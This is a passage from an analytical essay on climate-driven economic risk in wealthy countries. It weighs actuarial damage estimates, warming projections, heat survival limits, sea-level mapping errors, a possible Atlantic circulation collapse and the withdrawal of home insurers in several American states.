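The word "contraction" is also misleading, because damage functions usually measure a loss against what GDP would have been without climate change. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year from 2023, it would be about three times its present size by 2080. Losing half of that would still leave it about 50 percent larger than today, so the world would not be poorer on average. But a government that had borrowed expecting its economy to triple would be in serious trouble, because its debt ratio would be twice what it had planned.

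The actuaries reply that ordinary models leave out the worst dangers. In 2022 the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and regulators, estimated that present policies would reduce world GDP by 18 percent by 2100, but warned that this figure left out extreme weather, sea level rise, migration and conflict. Most such models also leave out tipping points. In an early method, the economist William Nordhaus assumed that climate change would barely affect 87 percent of the economy, mainly because the work happens indoors. Some results are hard to believe, such as one British investor's report that warming of 3°C or more would reduce its returns by 0.1 percent a year, half the reduction it expected from an orderly move away from fossil fuels.

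The actuaries argue that leaving out a danger because it is uncertain amounts to estimating it at zero. Trust and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is prudent to start with the highest estimate of the loss and lower it as evidence comes in. That rule is sensible for deciding how much capital an insurer should hold, but it is a poor way to find the most likely outcome because the result depends on the most extreme assumption anyone makes.

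The actuaries are right that the low estimates deserve little trust. Estimates based on economic data, collected by the same network of central banks, range from a 2 to a 44 percent loss by 2100 for about 3°C of warming, and another method gives 63 percent. But the IFoA's curve doesn't model the missing tipping points, migration and conflict either, so it can't show whether they would cost 5 percent of GDP or 40. The central banks' estimates also leave out much of what people would do to adapt, which would cost money but reduce the damage.

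### What "catastrophic" means

The 2025 *Planetary Solvency* report includes a severity scale adapted from *Climate Endgame*, a paper by Kemp and colleagues. *Climate Endgame* set thresholds at the loss of 10 percent of the world's people, which has some historical precedent, and 25 percent, which has none. Kemp and colleagues call these thresholds partly arbitrary.

| Category | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
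|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | At least 1 percent | More than 80 million | Below 1.5°C |
| Severe | At least 5 percent | More than 400 million | Held to 1.5°C after exceeding it |
| Decimation | At least 10 percent | More than 800 million | Held to 2°C |
| Catastrophic | At least 25 percent | More than 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Extreme | At least 50 percent | More than 4 billion | 3°C or more |

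On its web page for the report, the IFoA says it is a mistake to read across a row and conclude that 2°C of warming would kill 2 billion people. Each column is a separate scale. A hospital may similarly classify both a high fever and a failing organ as critical, even if neither caused the other. The report did not forecast deaths because its authors found too little research to support one.

The layout is still confusing because the columns are so unequal. Warming of 2°C by the middle of the century is the IPCC's best estimate under SSP2-4.5 and roughly what scientists expect, while the death of 2 billion people has no precedent. Using the same word for both makes the expected warming sound as unprecedented as the deaths. Two further columns cover nature and society. The society column includes the forced migration of billions of people, but no column covers public debt.

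The report rates economic losses in the "decimation" or "catastrophic" class as "possible" by 2050, which it defines as a 40 to 60 percent chance. This is an extraordinary claim, since losses in these classes are at least 10 percent of world GDP. It rests on its authors' judgment and on an estimate of a 19 percent loss by 2050, from a 2024 paper by Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* retracted in December 2025.

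### What *Parasol Lost* adds

*Parasol Lost* (Trust, Bettis and colleagues, 2026), the next IFoA report, is mainly about climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's central estimate is 3°C, with a 90 percent chance that it lies between 2°C and 5°C. The report presents evidence for the upper part of that range. Satellite measurements show that the gap between the energy Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off has doubled in recent decades, to a level that models with low sensitivity do not reproduce. Warming has sped up from about 0.18°C to 0.27°C per decade. Some studies of the distant past also suggest that sensitivity is high.

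The title refers to air pollution, which reflects sunlight and has offset about 0.5°C of warming. As countries clean up their air, they lose that cooling. If the pollution was offsetting more warming than scientists thought, greenhouse gases must also cause more warming than they thought. The evidence isn't settled, since a few hot years may partly reflect natural variation, and estimates from the distant past depend on how researchers treat slow changes such as melting ice sheets.

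The report adds to the first two assumptions behind the 50 percent figure, on how much the world will warm and how fast, and would bring the dates forward. It adds nothing to the third assumption because it reprints the 2023 damage curves unchanged.

Trust and colleagues draw a new conclusion from the old curves, that climate damage overtakes economic growth of 3 percent a year between 1.5°C and 2°C. This seems to confuse two quantities. The curves show the total share of GDP lost at each temperature, so a loss of 3 percent sets the economy back by one year of growth, once. To stop growth, climate change would have to destroy a further 3 percent or so every year. The claim also fits badly with a post on the IFoA's blog, where *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* put the start of significant losses between 2°C and 3°C.

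### A five-year shock

Some analysts model a short shock, because estimates of losses in 2080 are of little use to a bank whose loans fall due in five years or a finance ministry planning its next few budgets. They choose a set of events that could happen close together, estimate how much output each would destroy, and then estimate how the total loss would affect loans, bonds or tax receipts. Jones and colleagues list events that could be used: harvest failures in several regions at once, the collapse of a fishery, disrupted trade and extreme weather.

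The Climate Financial Risk Forum, an industry group sponsored by British financial regulators, has published a scenario in which climate damage and damage to nature together cut world GDP by 15 to 20 percent over five years. *Parasol Lost* describes the scenario as "plausible but severe". The fall would be about as deep as the Great Depression, when world output fell by an estimated 15 percent between 1929 and 1932, and around five times as deep as the pandemic recession of 2020. The average country would meet Barro's test for an economic disaster.

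A short shock is easier to link to public debt than a loss in 2080. The fall in GDP alone would raise a debt ratio of 100 percent to between 118 and 125 percent, before the government borrows for rescue or rebuilding. Bondholders and voters would react to the increase within the same five years, so an analyst can compare the result with past crises.

The main weakness of these scenarios is the choice of events. Analysts can deepen the recession by adding another failed harvest, and requiring events to be "plausible" doesn't clearly limit what they can add. Without a probability, insurers can't tell whether a scenario is more or less likely than the 1-in-200 loss they must be able to survive. A five-year window also shows little of what happens afterwards. A country that loses 15 percent of its output and recovers in three years has had a severe recession, but if the output never returns,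 the government must support the same debt and the same pensioners from a permanently smaller economy.

### What the standard pathways leave out

Shared socioeconomic pathways begin as short stories about how the world might develop. Researchers turn each story into figures for population, education, the growth of cities and GDP in every country. Six teams then feed these figures into models of energy and land use to calculate the greenhouse gas emissions each world would produce. They also run the models with climate policies strong enough to meet a chosen limit on warming. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* reproduces a chart of this process, which yielded 24 baseline scenarios and 81 with climate policy.

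SSP3, "regional rivalry", is the story closest to a compound scenario. In it, nationalism revives, and governments put their own food and energy security ahead of trade and cooperation. Incomes grow slowly, inequality persists and population rises quickly in poor countries, which makes it hard for people to adapt. When Kemp and colleagues combined SSP3's population with the warming in SSP3-7.0, they found that about 2 billion people would live in extremely hot areas by 2070, compared with 30 million today.

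The main advantage of the pathways is that such figures are comparable across hundreds of studies. Their main limitation is that the causes run in only one direction. Population and GDP determine emissions, and emissions determine warming, but warming does not then reduce GDP or move people. This explains why the hottest pathway, SSP5-8.5, is also the richest. The designers left out climate damage on purpose so that other researchers could add it, so this result is better understood as a starting point. Trust and colleagues called it incorrect in 2023, and their criticism is fair when a bank or pension fund uses the figure as if it were a forecast.

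The omission matters a great deal for a scenario built on feedback, because it removes link 8. The basic pathways also leave out public debt, so economists who use SSP3 to study debt have to add a government budget. SSP3 assumes low international migration, because rival states keep their borders closed. A study that uses it as the worst case for wealthy countries will therefore combine slow growth and severe warming with fewer arrivals from abroad, unless researchers add more migrants.

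## Where and when places may become too hot or too wet to live in

These collapse scenarios begin with places becoming uninhabitable. Heat and rising seas will make many places in wealthy countries more dangerous and more expensive to live in. Few will become physically unsurvivable this century, so most of the argument is about how much protection costs and how often it fails.

### How much warming to expect

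Present policies put the world on course for a little under 3°C of warming by 2100. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from a research group that converts governments' policies and promises into temperatures, gives four projections, in degrees above the pre-industrial level:

| What governments do | Best estimate for 2100 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Continue present policies | 2.7 | 2.2–3.4 |
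| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 | 2.1–3.2 |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | 2.1 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Meet every target they have announced | 1.9 | 1.5–2.4 |

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects 2.8°C of warming under present policies and 2.6°C if governments keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). UNEP used the Tracker's data from the previous year, so its agreement with the Tracker is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be. Even on UNEP's most ambitious path, warming passes 1.5°C and peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C around the middle of the century. That path requires cutting global emissions by 45 percent by 2035, but present pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Some press reports get the date of the projected warming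 wrong. IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more* gives 2.7°C to 3.1°C for 2050, about 50 years too early.

Scientists disagree about whether warming has sped up. *How not to detect warming acceleration* (Hausfather, 2026) fitted a trend line to global temperatures and found warming of 0.18°C per decade up to 2012 and 0.35°C per decade since. In the raw data, a change this large would appear about 6 percent of the time even if warming had been steady, which just misses the usual 5 percent cutoff for statistical significance. *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) removed the estimated effects of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific), volcanoes and the sun, and found a speed-up with 98 percent confidence.

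Hausfather also thinks warming has sped up, but he objects to a paper by Jin and Pu that puts the recent rate at 0.40°C per decade. He ran their method on 5,000 simulated records in which warming never changed pace, and it wrongly found a speed-up in 22 to 34 percent of them. Starting from 1.4°C in 2025, the world would reach 2°C in about 2058 at the old rate and in about 2042 at 0.35°C per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf expect warming to pass 1.5°C by 2030, a date described as reasonable on RealClimate (2026), a site written by climate scientists.

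Climate sensitivity matters more for the end of the century. The blogger justdean compares three recent results in *Climate Sensitivity*. James Hansen and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 4.8 ± 1.2°C from the end of the last ice age. Cooper and colleagues used the same period but corrected for where the temperature changed, and got 2.1°C to 4.1°C. Myhre and colleagues used the satellite record of Earth's energy imbalance, which is evidence against a low sensitivity. Together these results make a low sensitivity unlikely, but they don't establish a very high one.

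In *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (June 2026), Hansen predicted a record year, partly because he believes climate sensitivity is high. One record year wouldn't prove him right about sensitivity, since natural variation also affects annual temperatures. Even if he is right, only about two thirds of the eventual warming may arrive within a century, according to Trust and colleagues. IntelliNews reports that an ETH Zurich study, which graded climate models against recent observations, points to about 25 percent more warming than official projections. Raising 2.7°C by 25 percent would give about 3.4°C, the top of the Tracker's range. A finance ministry could reasonably plan for 2.7°C and test its plans against 3.4°C.

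### Heat the body cannot shed

The body tries to keep its core at 36°C to 37°C, and in hot air it loses heat mainly by evaporating sweat (*How hot is too hot for people?*, 2025 review). Humid air slows evaporation. Wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, combines heat and humidity in one number. At 40°C and about 70 percent humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is 35°C. On a Phoenix afternoon at 45°C and 15 percent humidity, it is only about 23°C.

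In *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010), Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber set the theoretical limit for human survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. Skin is at about the same temperature, so sweat no longer carries heat away, and a healthy person resting in the shade would die after several hours. They calculated that the world would have to warm by about 7°C before such conditions made whole regions uninhabitable.

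Daniel Vecellio and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University tested the limit of heat tolerance in young, healthy adults. Each volunteer swallowed a temperature sensor and did light activity in a climate chamber. The researchers raised the heat or humidity in steps until the volunteer's core temperature kept climbing instead of leveling off. In humid air this happened at a wet-bulb temperature of 30°C to 31°C. In very hot, dry air it happened at 25°C to 28°C, because the volunteers couldn't sweat fast enough.

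The 35°C limit is the point at which a resting person cannot survive for long, while the 31°C limit is the point at which a lightly active person begins to overheat and needs to stop or go somewhere cooler. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends looking for dangerous combinations of heat, humidity, airflow, clothing and activity rather than a single threshold. Outdoor workers reach their limit sooner than people at rest. Direct sun, heavy work, protective clothing and age all lower the limit, according to *Who Pays the Heat Debt?*, a 2026 article on heat and labor.

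Weather stations in South Asia and around the Persian Gulf have already recorded short episodes of wet-bulb temperatures close to 35°C. In 2023 Vecellio, Huber and colleagues applied the laboratory limits on heat tolerance to climate projections. At 2°C of warming, they found most of the exposure in Pakistan, northern India, eastern China and sub-Saharan Africa. At about 3°C, dangerous hours begin in the United States, from Florida to New York and from Houston to Chicago. Under present policies, then, people without cooling in the American South would be in danger for some hours each year. That would be a serious burden on hospitals and power grids, but far less severe than the empty cities some scenarios describe.

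### Deaths in European summers

Europe's heatwaves stay far below a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C but still kill tens of thousands of people. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimated 50,391 heat deaths in 854 cities between June and August 2026, with a range of 46,026 to 53,878. They applied the past relationship between temperature and deaths for each city and age group to 2026 temperatures, then repeated the calculation for a world without human-caused warming. The estimate without that warming was about 32,600 deaths, or 65 percent, lower.

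The same cities had about 28,000 heat deaths in 2003 and 29,000 in 2022, according to *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026). The cities hold only about 40 percent of the population of the countries covered, so their totals can't be compared with estimates for the whole continent, such as the Barcelona institute ISGlobal's estimate of more than 62,000 heat deaths across 32 European countries in the summer of 2024.

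The age-adjusted death rate from heat in 2026 was 380 per million in southern Europe and 129 in northern Europe. Italy's was 561. People aged 85 or over accounted for 45 percent of the deaths. The estimates depend on how people responded to heat in the past, so they may be too high for cities that have since installed a lot of air conditioning and too low for cities whose hospitals were overwhelmed.

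About three in 10,000 residents of these cities died from the heat. That is a public health disaster, but it doesn't make Rome or Seville uninhabitable. The heat does make living there more expensive, because homes need cooling and old people need someone to check on them. It will get worse, because Europe is warming faster than the world as a whole. Barnes and colleagues estimate that the continent is 2.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature, compared with almost 1.5°C for the world.

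A heatwave in the Australian state of Victoria in early 2009 caused an estimated 374 extra deaths, about twice as many as the Black Saturday bushfires that followed.

### The human climate niche

Survival limits leave out farming, work and comfort. Chi Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the human climate niche*, tried to include these indirectly by measuring where people have chosen to live. They compared population with average annual temperature and rainfall today, 500 years ago and 6,000 years ago. In each period, people were concentrated in places averaging about 11°C to 15°C. For the future, they distributed the expected population across a warmer world in the same proportions by climate as in the past, then compared the result with where people would live if nobody moved. The difference is the number of people "outside the niche".

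"Future of the Human Climate Niche" (2020) projects that by 2070, 1 to 3 billion people will live outside the range of climates where people have historically lived, depending on population growth and emissions. In the worst case, a third of humanity would live where the average annual temperature is above 29°C. In 2020, 0.8 percent of the world's land was that hot, mostly in the Sahara. Kemp and colleagues used the paper's 29°C threshold in their map of unstable states.

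Timothy Lenton and colleagues (2023) refined the method in *Quantifying the human cost of global warming*. They found a second, smaller concentration of people near 27°C, mainly in South Asia, and estimated that more than 600 million people were already outside the niche. At 2.7°C of warming, 22 to 39 percent of the world's people would be outside it by the end of the century. They also estimated that about 2 billion people would live above 29°C at 2.7°C of warming, compared with 400 million at 1.5°C.

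People settled in mild places partly because of rivers, good soil, trade and fewer tropical diseases, and their descendants stayed, so past settlement doesn't show where people can live. Singapore, for example, averages about 28°C and is among the richest places on Earth. Annual averages also don't show how deadly the hottest season is. Phoenix averages about 24°C, well below Singapore, but its summers are far more dangerous for someone without cooling.

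Xu and colleagues can reply that the pattern held through 6,000 years of changing technology, and that crops and livestock cluster in much the same climates. This is a good reason to expect trouble for farmers in very hot countries, but a much weaker reason to expect it in a wealthy city that imports its food. The niche is best used to estimate how many people will face conditions with little precedent, and it is a poor guide to how many of them will move.

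Few residents of wealthy countries live near the 29°C line. Neither Seville, which averages about 19°C, nor Phoenix would cross it this century on present policies. Lenton and colleagues found that Australia has one of the largest increases in exposed land, but few people live on that land. Darwin, the main city of the far north, averages almost 28°C and has about 150,000 residents. The Gulf is the main exception among wealthy regions, because Dubai already averages about 28°C.

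### Phoenix and the Gulf

Heat alone does not determine where people can live. Large numbers of people have moved to extremely hot places when there was work and someone could pay for cooling. Phoenix grew from about 107,000 people in 1950 to 1.6 million in 2020, and the United Arab Emirates has grown from about 300,000 in 1970 to more than 10 million.

*Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca et al., 2016) found that the effect of a very hot day on American death rates fell by about 75 percent after 1960, and that home air conditioning explained nearly all of the decline. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, counted 645 heat-related deaths in its record summer of 2023, or about 140 per million residents. That rate is well below the estimate for southern Europe in 2026, although Phoenix is much hotter. Part of the gap arises because the county confirms individual deaths, while the European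 figure is a statistical estimate of excess deaths.

Protection from heat is uneven. Close to half of those who died in Maricopa County in 2023 were homeless, and most of those who died indoors had no working air conditioning. Doctors and coroners recorded 21,518 heat-related deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2023, and the annual number rose by 117 percent, according to *Heat Stress Metrics for US Census Tracts 1998–2020*. Heat deaths can therefore rise even in a country that has the technology to prevent most of them.

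Living safely in a very hot city depends on electricity that never fails for long. Brian Stone and colleagues (2023) modeled a citywide blackout in Phoenix during a heatwave, with two days of total failure followed by a gradual recovery. They estimated that about 800,000 people would need emergency medical care and nearly 13,000 would die, about 20 times the county's heat deaths in all of 2023. A less severe blackout occurred in July 2024, when Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than 2 million customers around Houston, some of them for over a week, and several people died in the heat. In Phoenix, demand for cooling during a heatwave is more likely than a storm to cause a blackout.

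Water limits growth more than heat does. Phoenix uses groundwater and rivers that also supply farms and other states, and in 2023 Arizona stopped approving new subdivisions around the city that would rely on groundwater alone. The Gulf states make most of their drinking water from the sea, which takes a lot of energy. Climate Action Tracker cites the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a warning to countries that buy fossil fuels. The Gulf states are also vulnerable to a closure, because the strait carries much of the oil and gas they sell to pay for cooling and much of the food they import.

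Some people, such as builders and the crews who repair power lines, must also work outside. Gulf governments ban most outdoor work in the middle of the day in summer, which protects workers but shortens the working day. Jeremy Pal and Elfatih Eltahir (2016) projected that, on the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5, the wet-bulb temperature in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Doha would pass 35°C several times in the last 30 years of this century. A city whose residents stayed indoors could survive a few such days if essential systems, such as power and air conditioning, kept working.

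The Gulf is also a poor model for other wealthy states. Foreigners make up almost nine tenths of the population of the Emirates, and most of them must leave if they lose their jobs, so the government can shrink its population in a bad decade without supporting the people who go. Arizona and Andalusia have to look after residents who are old, ill or out of work, the people most at risk from heat.

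### Land below the sea

The IPCC projects that average sea level will rise 0.28 to 1.01 meters by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. It can't rule out a rise of nearly 2 meters if the polar ice sheets break up quickly under very high emissions. Researchers count the people at risk by comparing the height of the land with the height of the sea, but many have started from the wrong sea level.

*Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments* (Seeger and Minderhoud, 2026) reviewed 385 studies and found that more than 99 percent had mishandled the comparison between land elevation and sea level or failed to document it. About 90 percent had used a geoid instead of measured sea level. A geoid is a mathematical surface that shows where a calm ocean would lie under gravity and the Earth's rotation, but winds, currents, temperature and salt also affect actual sea level. At the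 coast, measured sea level is on average about 25 centimeters higher than the geoid, nearly as much as the low end of the IPCC's projected rise for the century. In parts of Southeast Asia and the Pacific, the difference is more than a meter.

In 2015, Minderhoud noticed that international maps overstated the height of Vietnam's Mekong Delta. They put the land 1.5 to 2 meters above the sea, but almost everywhere the water stood only a few decimeters below the ground, according to Wageningen University's *Sea levels are much higher than often assumed. How is that possible?* (2026). Starting from the correct current sea level, a rise of 1 meter would put the homes of 77 to 132 million people below sea level, 48 to 68 percent more people than the usual method gives.

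This correction barely changes the outlook for wealthy countries. The geoid is close to the real sea level in northern and western Europe and the eastern United States, and it is often too high on the northern Mediterranean coast. Western governments also tend to have their own measurements, according to *Sea level worldwide higher than previously assumed* by Deltares, a Dutch research institute that took part in the work. The error mainly led to underestimates of the danger in poorer countries, so it matters more for link 5, on migration, than for link 1.

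The count excludes dikes like those in the Netherlands. The Dutch national fund for flood protection and fresh water spends between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of GDP a year. Few countries could protect themselves as cheaply, because the Dutch coast is short and has much valuable property behind it.

The American South is harder to defend from the sea. Miami stands on porous limestone, so seawater can rise through the ground behind a wall. Louisiana has lost about 5,000 square kilometers of coastal land since the 1930s, mainly because the land is sinking, canals have cut up the marshes and levees keep out the river mud that used to rebuild them. Small coastal towns in such places are the most likely in a wealthy country to become uninhabitable. Many will reach that point before the sea covers their streets, when a government declines to pay for another wall or insurers leave.

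### If the Atlantic circulation fails

Heat and sea level do less harm in northern Europe than anywhere else in the wealthy world, but the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which helps keep the region mild, could collapse. Schwartz and Randall imagined a scenario in which it collapses in 2010.

Fresh water from rain and melting ice weakens the Atlantic circulation. Warmer air also weakens it, because the sea loses less heat to the air and its surface water stays lighter. A weaker circulation then brings less salt from the tropics, which makes the northern water lighter still. This feedback could have a tipping point, past which the circulation would collapse even without further warming.

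*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 meeting of 61 specialists from 11 countries. They broadly agreed that the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) will weaken as the world warms, but disagreed about whether it has already weakened since 1850 and whether realistic emissions could push it past a tipping point. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, which is too short to separate a human-caused trend from natural swings. Many experiments also test the circulation by adding unrealistic amounts of fresh water to a model ocean, and a circulation that collapses in that test may still withstand a rise in carbon dioxide.

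In 2021 the IPCC had medium confidence that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) would not collapse abruptly before 2100, but Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen (2023) estimated that it would most likely collapse around the middle of this century. They relied on statistical early-warning signs, such as ocean temperatures that take longer to settle after each disturbance. Specialists who met in 2026 broadly agreed that such signs are not yet reliable because they can give false alarms, so the Ditlevsens' date deserves little weight.

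Climate simulations are more worrying after 2100. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) examined simulations that continue into later centuries and found that the Atlantic overturning circulation shut down in 70 percent of runs with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. These percentages come from a small set of runs and are not probabilities. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models with extreme greenhouse gas levels or extreme amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened in all of them but never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica kept drawing deep water to the surface. The results are partly compatible, since some definitions of collapse include a circulation that has lost most of its strength and others do not.

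The pace of warming may matter as much as the amount. Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* reports that researchers at Utrecht University found the ocean circulation kept its strength beyond 5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose slowly, but could tip at 2°C when emissions stayed at or above today's level. Slow warming gives the deep ocean time to adjust. If this is right, governments can't judge how close the circulation is to tipping from a temperature threshold alone, and cutting emissions sooner lowers the risk even if the final temperature is the same.

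René van Westen and Michiel Baatsen (2025) modeled a collapsed AMOC in a world about 2°C warmer than pre-industrial times. In the coldest winter of a typical decade, temperatures fell to about −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo, though summers stayed warm. In a much hotter world, the general warming outweighed the loss of ocean heat. Paul Ritchie and colleagues (2020) found that a collapse would also dry out Britain and reduce the share of its land suitable for crops from 32 percent to 7 percent. Irrigation could prevent most of that loss but would cost more than the crops were worth.

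People live comfortably in Winnipeg and Novosibirsk, where winters are at least as cold as these London extremes, because their houses, pipes and railways are built for the cold. Britain would have to replace or adapt most of its own, but in models the decline takes several decades or longer, which would give a wealthy government time. Trust and colleagues warn that changed rainfall could reduce the world's capacity to grow wheat and maize, and Britain would need to import more of both. A collapse would also damage plans such as Gaia Vince's to settle people from the tropics in new northern cities, because some of those cities would be in the region that cooled most.

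## Insurance withdrawal and relocation inside wealthy countries

Insurers can leave a town decades before heat or rising seas make it unlivable. They sell home insurance one year at a time, while a typical American mortgage lasts 30 years, so a lender can't be sure the house securing its loan will stay insured. Link 2 of the chain, in which repeated damage drives out insurers and then residents, depends on this mismatch.

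### The proposed sequence

CleanTechnica (2025) reported on a LinkedIn essay that Günther Thallinger, a board member of the German insurer Allianz, published in March 2025. He expects insurers to stop covering many risks at 2.2°C to 3.4°C of warming, the full range that Climate Action Tracker gives for 2100 under present policies, according to The Daily Climate's *Insurers warn climate change could unravel financial markets and endanger capitalism*. Without insurance, he argued, banks could no longer offer mortgages or finance investments, and Common Dreams quotes his conclusion that "capitalism as we know it ceases to be viable." He was milder in *Climate change*, an Allianz statement with fellow board member Townsend, which says that insurers are expanding their cover but that customers may find the premiums unaffordable.

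Harris (2026), in *The Derailment Trap*, calls the sequence an "insurance–credit doom loop". The Climate and Community Institute's *The Insurance Crisis is a Housing Crisis* adds local government to it. When owners leave, a town collects less property tax, and rating agencies may downgrade its bonds, which makes borrowing for schools and roads more expensive. The full sequence has eight steps:

| Step | Evidence so far |
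|---|---|
| 1. Disaster losses rise | Yes, partly because people have built more in exposed places and rebuilding costs more |
| 2. Reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy, costs more | Yes, until 2024; prices have fallen since |
| 3. Insurers raise premiums, reduce cover or leave | Yes, in several American states |
| 4. Lenders refuse mortgages on uninsured homes | The rule exists, but state insurers have mostly kept it from taking effect |
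| 5. House prices fall | Only in comparison with safer places |
| 6. Property tax receipts fall | After major hurricanes, but not yet because of insurance alone |
| 7. Local services and defenses get worse | After major hurricanes |
| 8. People who can leave do | From some neighborhoods, but not from whole regions |

Harris begins with reinsurers, whose models, he writes, assumed that disasters happen independently of one another. Suppose an insurer covers *n* similar homes, and ρ is the correlation between the losses of any two of them. The variance of its average loss per home is

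σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*,

where σ² is the variance for a single home. With 10,000 homes and no correlation, the average loss typically swings by 1 percent as much as the loss on one home. If ρ is only 0.01, it swings by 10 percent as much. The insurer then needs roughly ten times as much spare capital, or has to buy reinsurance, so premiums rise even if the expected loss stays the same. Harris overstates the mistake, since the models have long allowed for one hurricane hitting many homes. His point applies better to disasters in different regions, which reinsurers count on not happening in the same year.

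### American premiums and house prices

Keys and Mulder's *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence on the early steps. Most American borrowers pay for insurance through the company that handles their mortgage, and Keys and Mulder extracted 74 million premiums for 2014 to 2024 from these companies' records. The average annual premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28 percent after inflation. Construction costs explain 35 percent of the rise, and a higher price for disaster risk 20 percent. Where disaster risk was one standard deviation higher, premiums were $220 higher in 2017 and $615 higher in 2024.

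To isolate the effect of reinsurance, researchers compared places with similar expected losses but different exposure to hurricanes and wildfires, which damage many homes at once. Premiums rose faster in the more exposed places, in step with reinsurance prices, which doubled between 2018 and 2024. In the most exposed tenth of zip codes, this added $425 to the annual premium and took nearly $44,000 off the value of the average home. For the most exposed quarter of homes, the loss of value was about $20,500, according to a *New York Times* report on the research (Brown and Rojanasakul 2025). Insurers also canceled policies in the most exposed counties.

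An extra $425 a year forever is worth $44,000 today only if buyers discount the future at about 1 percent a year. At a more usual 4 percent, it is worth less than $11,000. Buyers may therefore expect premiums to keep rising, or fear losing their insurance or the house itself. Keys and Mulder conclude that owners expect the higher costs to last.

The $44,000 loss is relative to what the homes would otherwise have been worth. In slides for a government housing conference, Mulder (2024) reported that disaster-exposed homes still gained more than $150,000 in value between 2020 and 2023. Most of their owners could have sold at a profit, unlike many American borrowers in 2008.

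High reinsurance prices also tend to come back down, because they attract new investors. At the January 2026 renewals, brokers reported that prices for disaster cover had dropped by more than 10 percent. A year of very large losses could push prices up again, but so far the prices in step 2 have risen and fallen around a rising trend. A spiral would require them to keep climbing without these falls.

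### California, Florida and Louisiana

California's insurers began to withdraw before the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. State rules stopped them from basing premiums on forward-looking wildfire models or on the cost of reinsurance, so several refused new customers. An essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking calls such rules self-defeating, because companies that can't update their models start to leave. Homeowners without private policies turned to the FAIR Plan, California's insurer of last resort. The number of homes it covered roughly tripled in five years, to more than 600,000 by late 2025. After the fires, the plan ran short of money and collected $1 billion from private insurers, which could pass up to half of this on to their customers across the state.

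In October 2026 the number of home policies at California's FAIR Plan fell for the first time on record, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). The plan lost 17,492 policies that month, but its total fell by only 4,951, or less than 1 percent. The state's insurance department partly credits its recent reforms, which let insurers use wildfire models and charge for reinsurance if they sell more policies in wildfire areas. But the FAIR Plan also raised its rates that month by an average of 29.1 percent, according to CBS News' *California FAIR Plan rates jump nearly 30%* (2026), so some owners may have left because of the price. The totals don't separate owners who found a private policy from those who went without insurance.

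Florida has gone much further in the same direction. Citizens, its state-backed insurer, had about 1.4 million policies at its peak in 2023 and fewer than 800,000 by the summer of 2025. In 2022 the state made it harder to sue insurers, and private companies then took over many of Citizens' customers. Florida's premiums are still among the highest in the country. In both states, insurers returned when they could charge more or expected to lose less in court. This weakens the claim that climate has already made large areas uninsurable at any price.

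Louisiana shows what can go wrong when small insurers take on storm risk. After Hurricane Ida in 2021 and several other storms, 12 insurers failed and more than a dozen others left, according to United Policyholders' *Climate Change Is Coming For Your Insurance*. The failures forced more than 40,000 people to wait for a state-backed program to settle their claims, some for four years. One owner's premium rose from $2,000 to $11,000. Many of the companies that took over Florida's policies are also small, and a direct hurricane hit on Miami would test them severely.

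Insurers can also withdraw by covering less of each loss, which counts of policies don't show. Inside Track x (Re)Insurance's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), a memo from an unnamed group of senior British and European insurance professionals, says the industry plans to raise prices, then restrict cover, then leave. In the United States, deductibles (the part of a claim that the owner pays) rose by 15 percent in 2024 and 24.5 percent in 2025, according to the Levy Economics Institute's *A Premium Crisis*. A family may have the insurance its lender requires and still be unable to afford repairs after a storm.

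### From insurance to mortgages and taxes

Harris writes that banks can't accept uninsured property as collateral. American rules are close to this for fire but looser for other dangers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies that guarantee roughly half of American mortgages, require insurance for at least 80 percent of the cost of rebuilding. But standard policies exclude earthquakes, and banks still lend to the large majority of Californian homeowners who don't buy separate earthquake cover. If insurers stopped covering wildfire, regulators could let banks lend without that cover too. People could then still buy and sell homes, but banks would carry more of the risk.

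Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, told senators that people in some disaster-prone areas will lose access to mortgages, according to e-mc2.gr's *An Insurance Crisis Compounded by Climate Change Threatens the Broader U.S. Economy*. This is still a forecast. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) and national housing surveys both found that the owners most likely to be uninsured are those with low incomes and those who have paid off their mortgages. Owners without a mortgage have no lender requiring them to buy insurance. Uninsured owners' losses would fall on poorer families and on disaster aid before they reached a bank.

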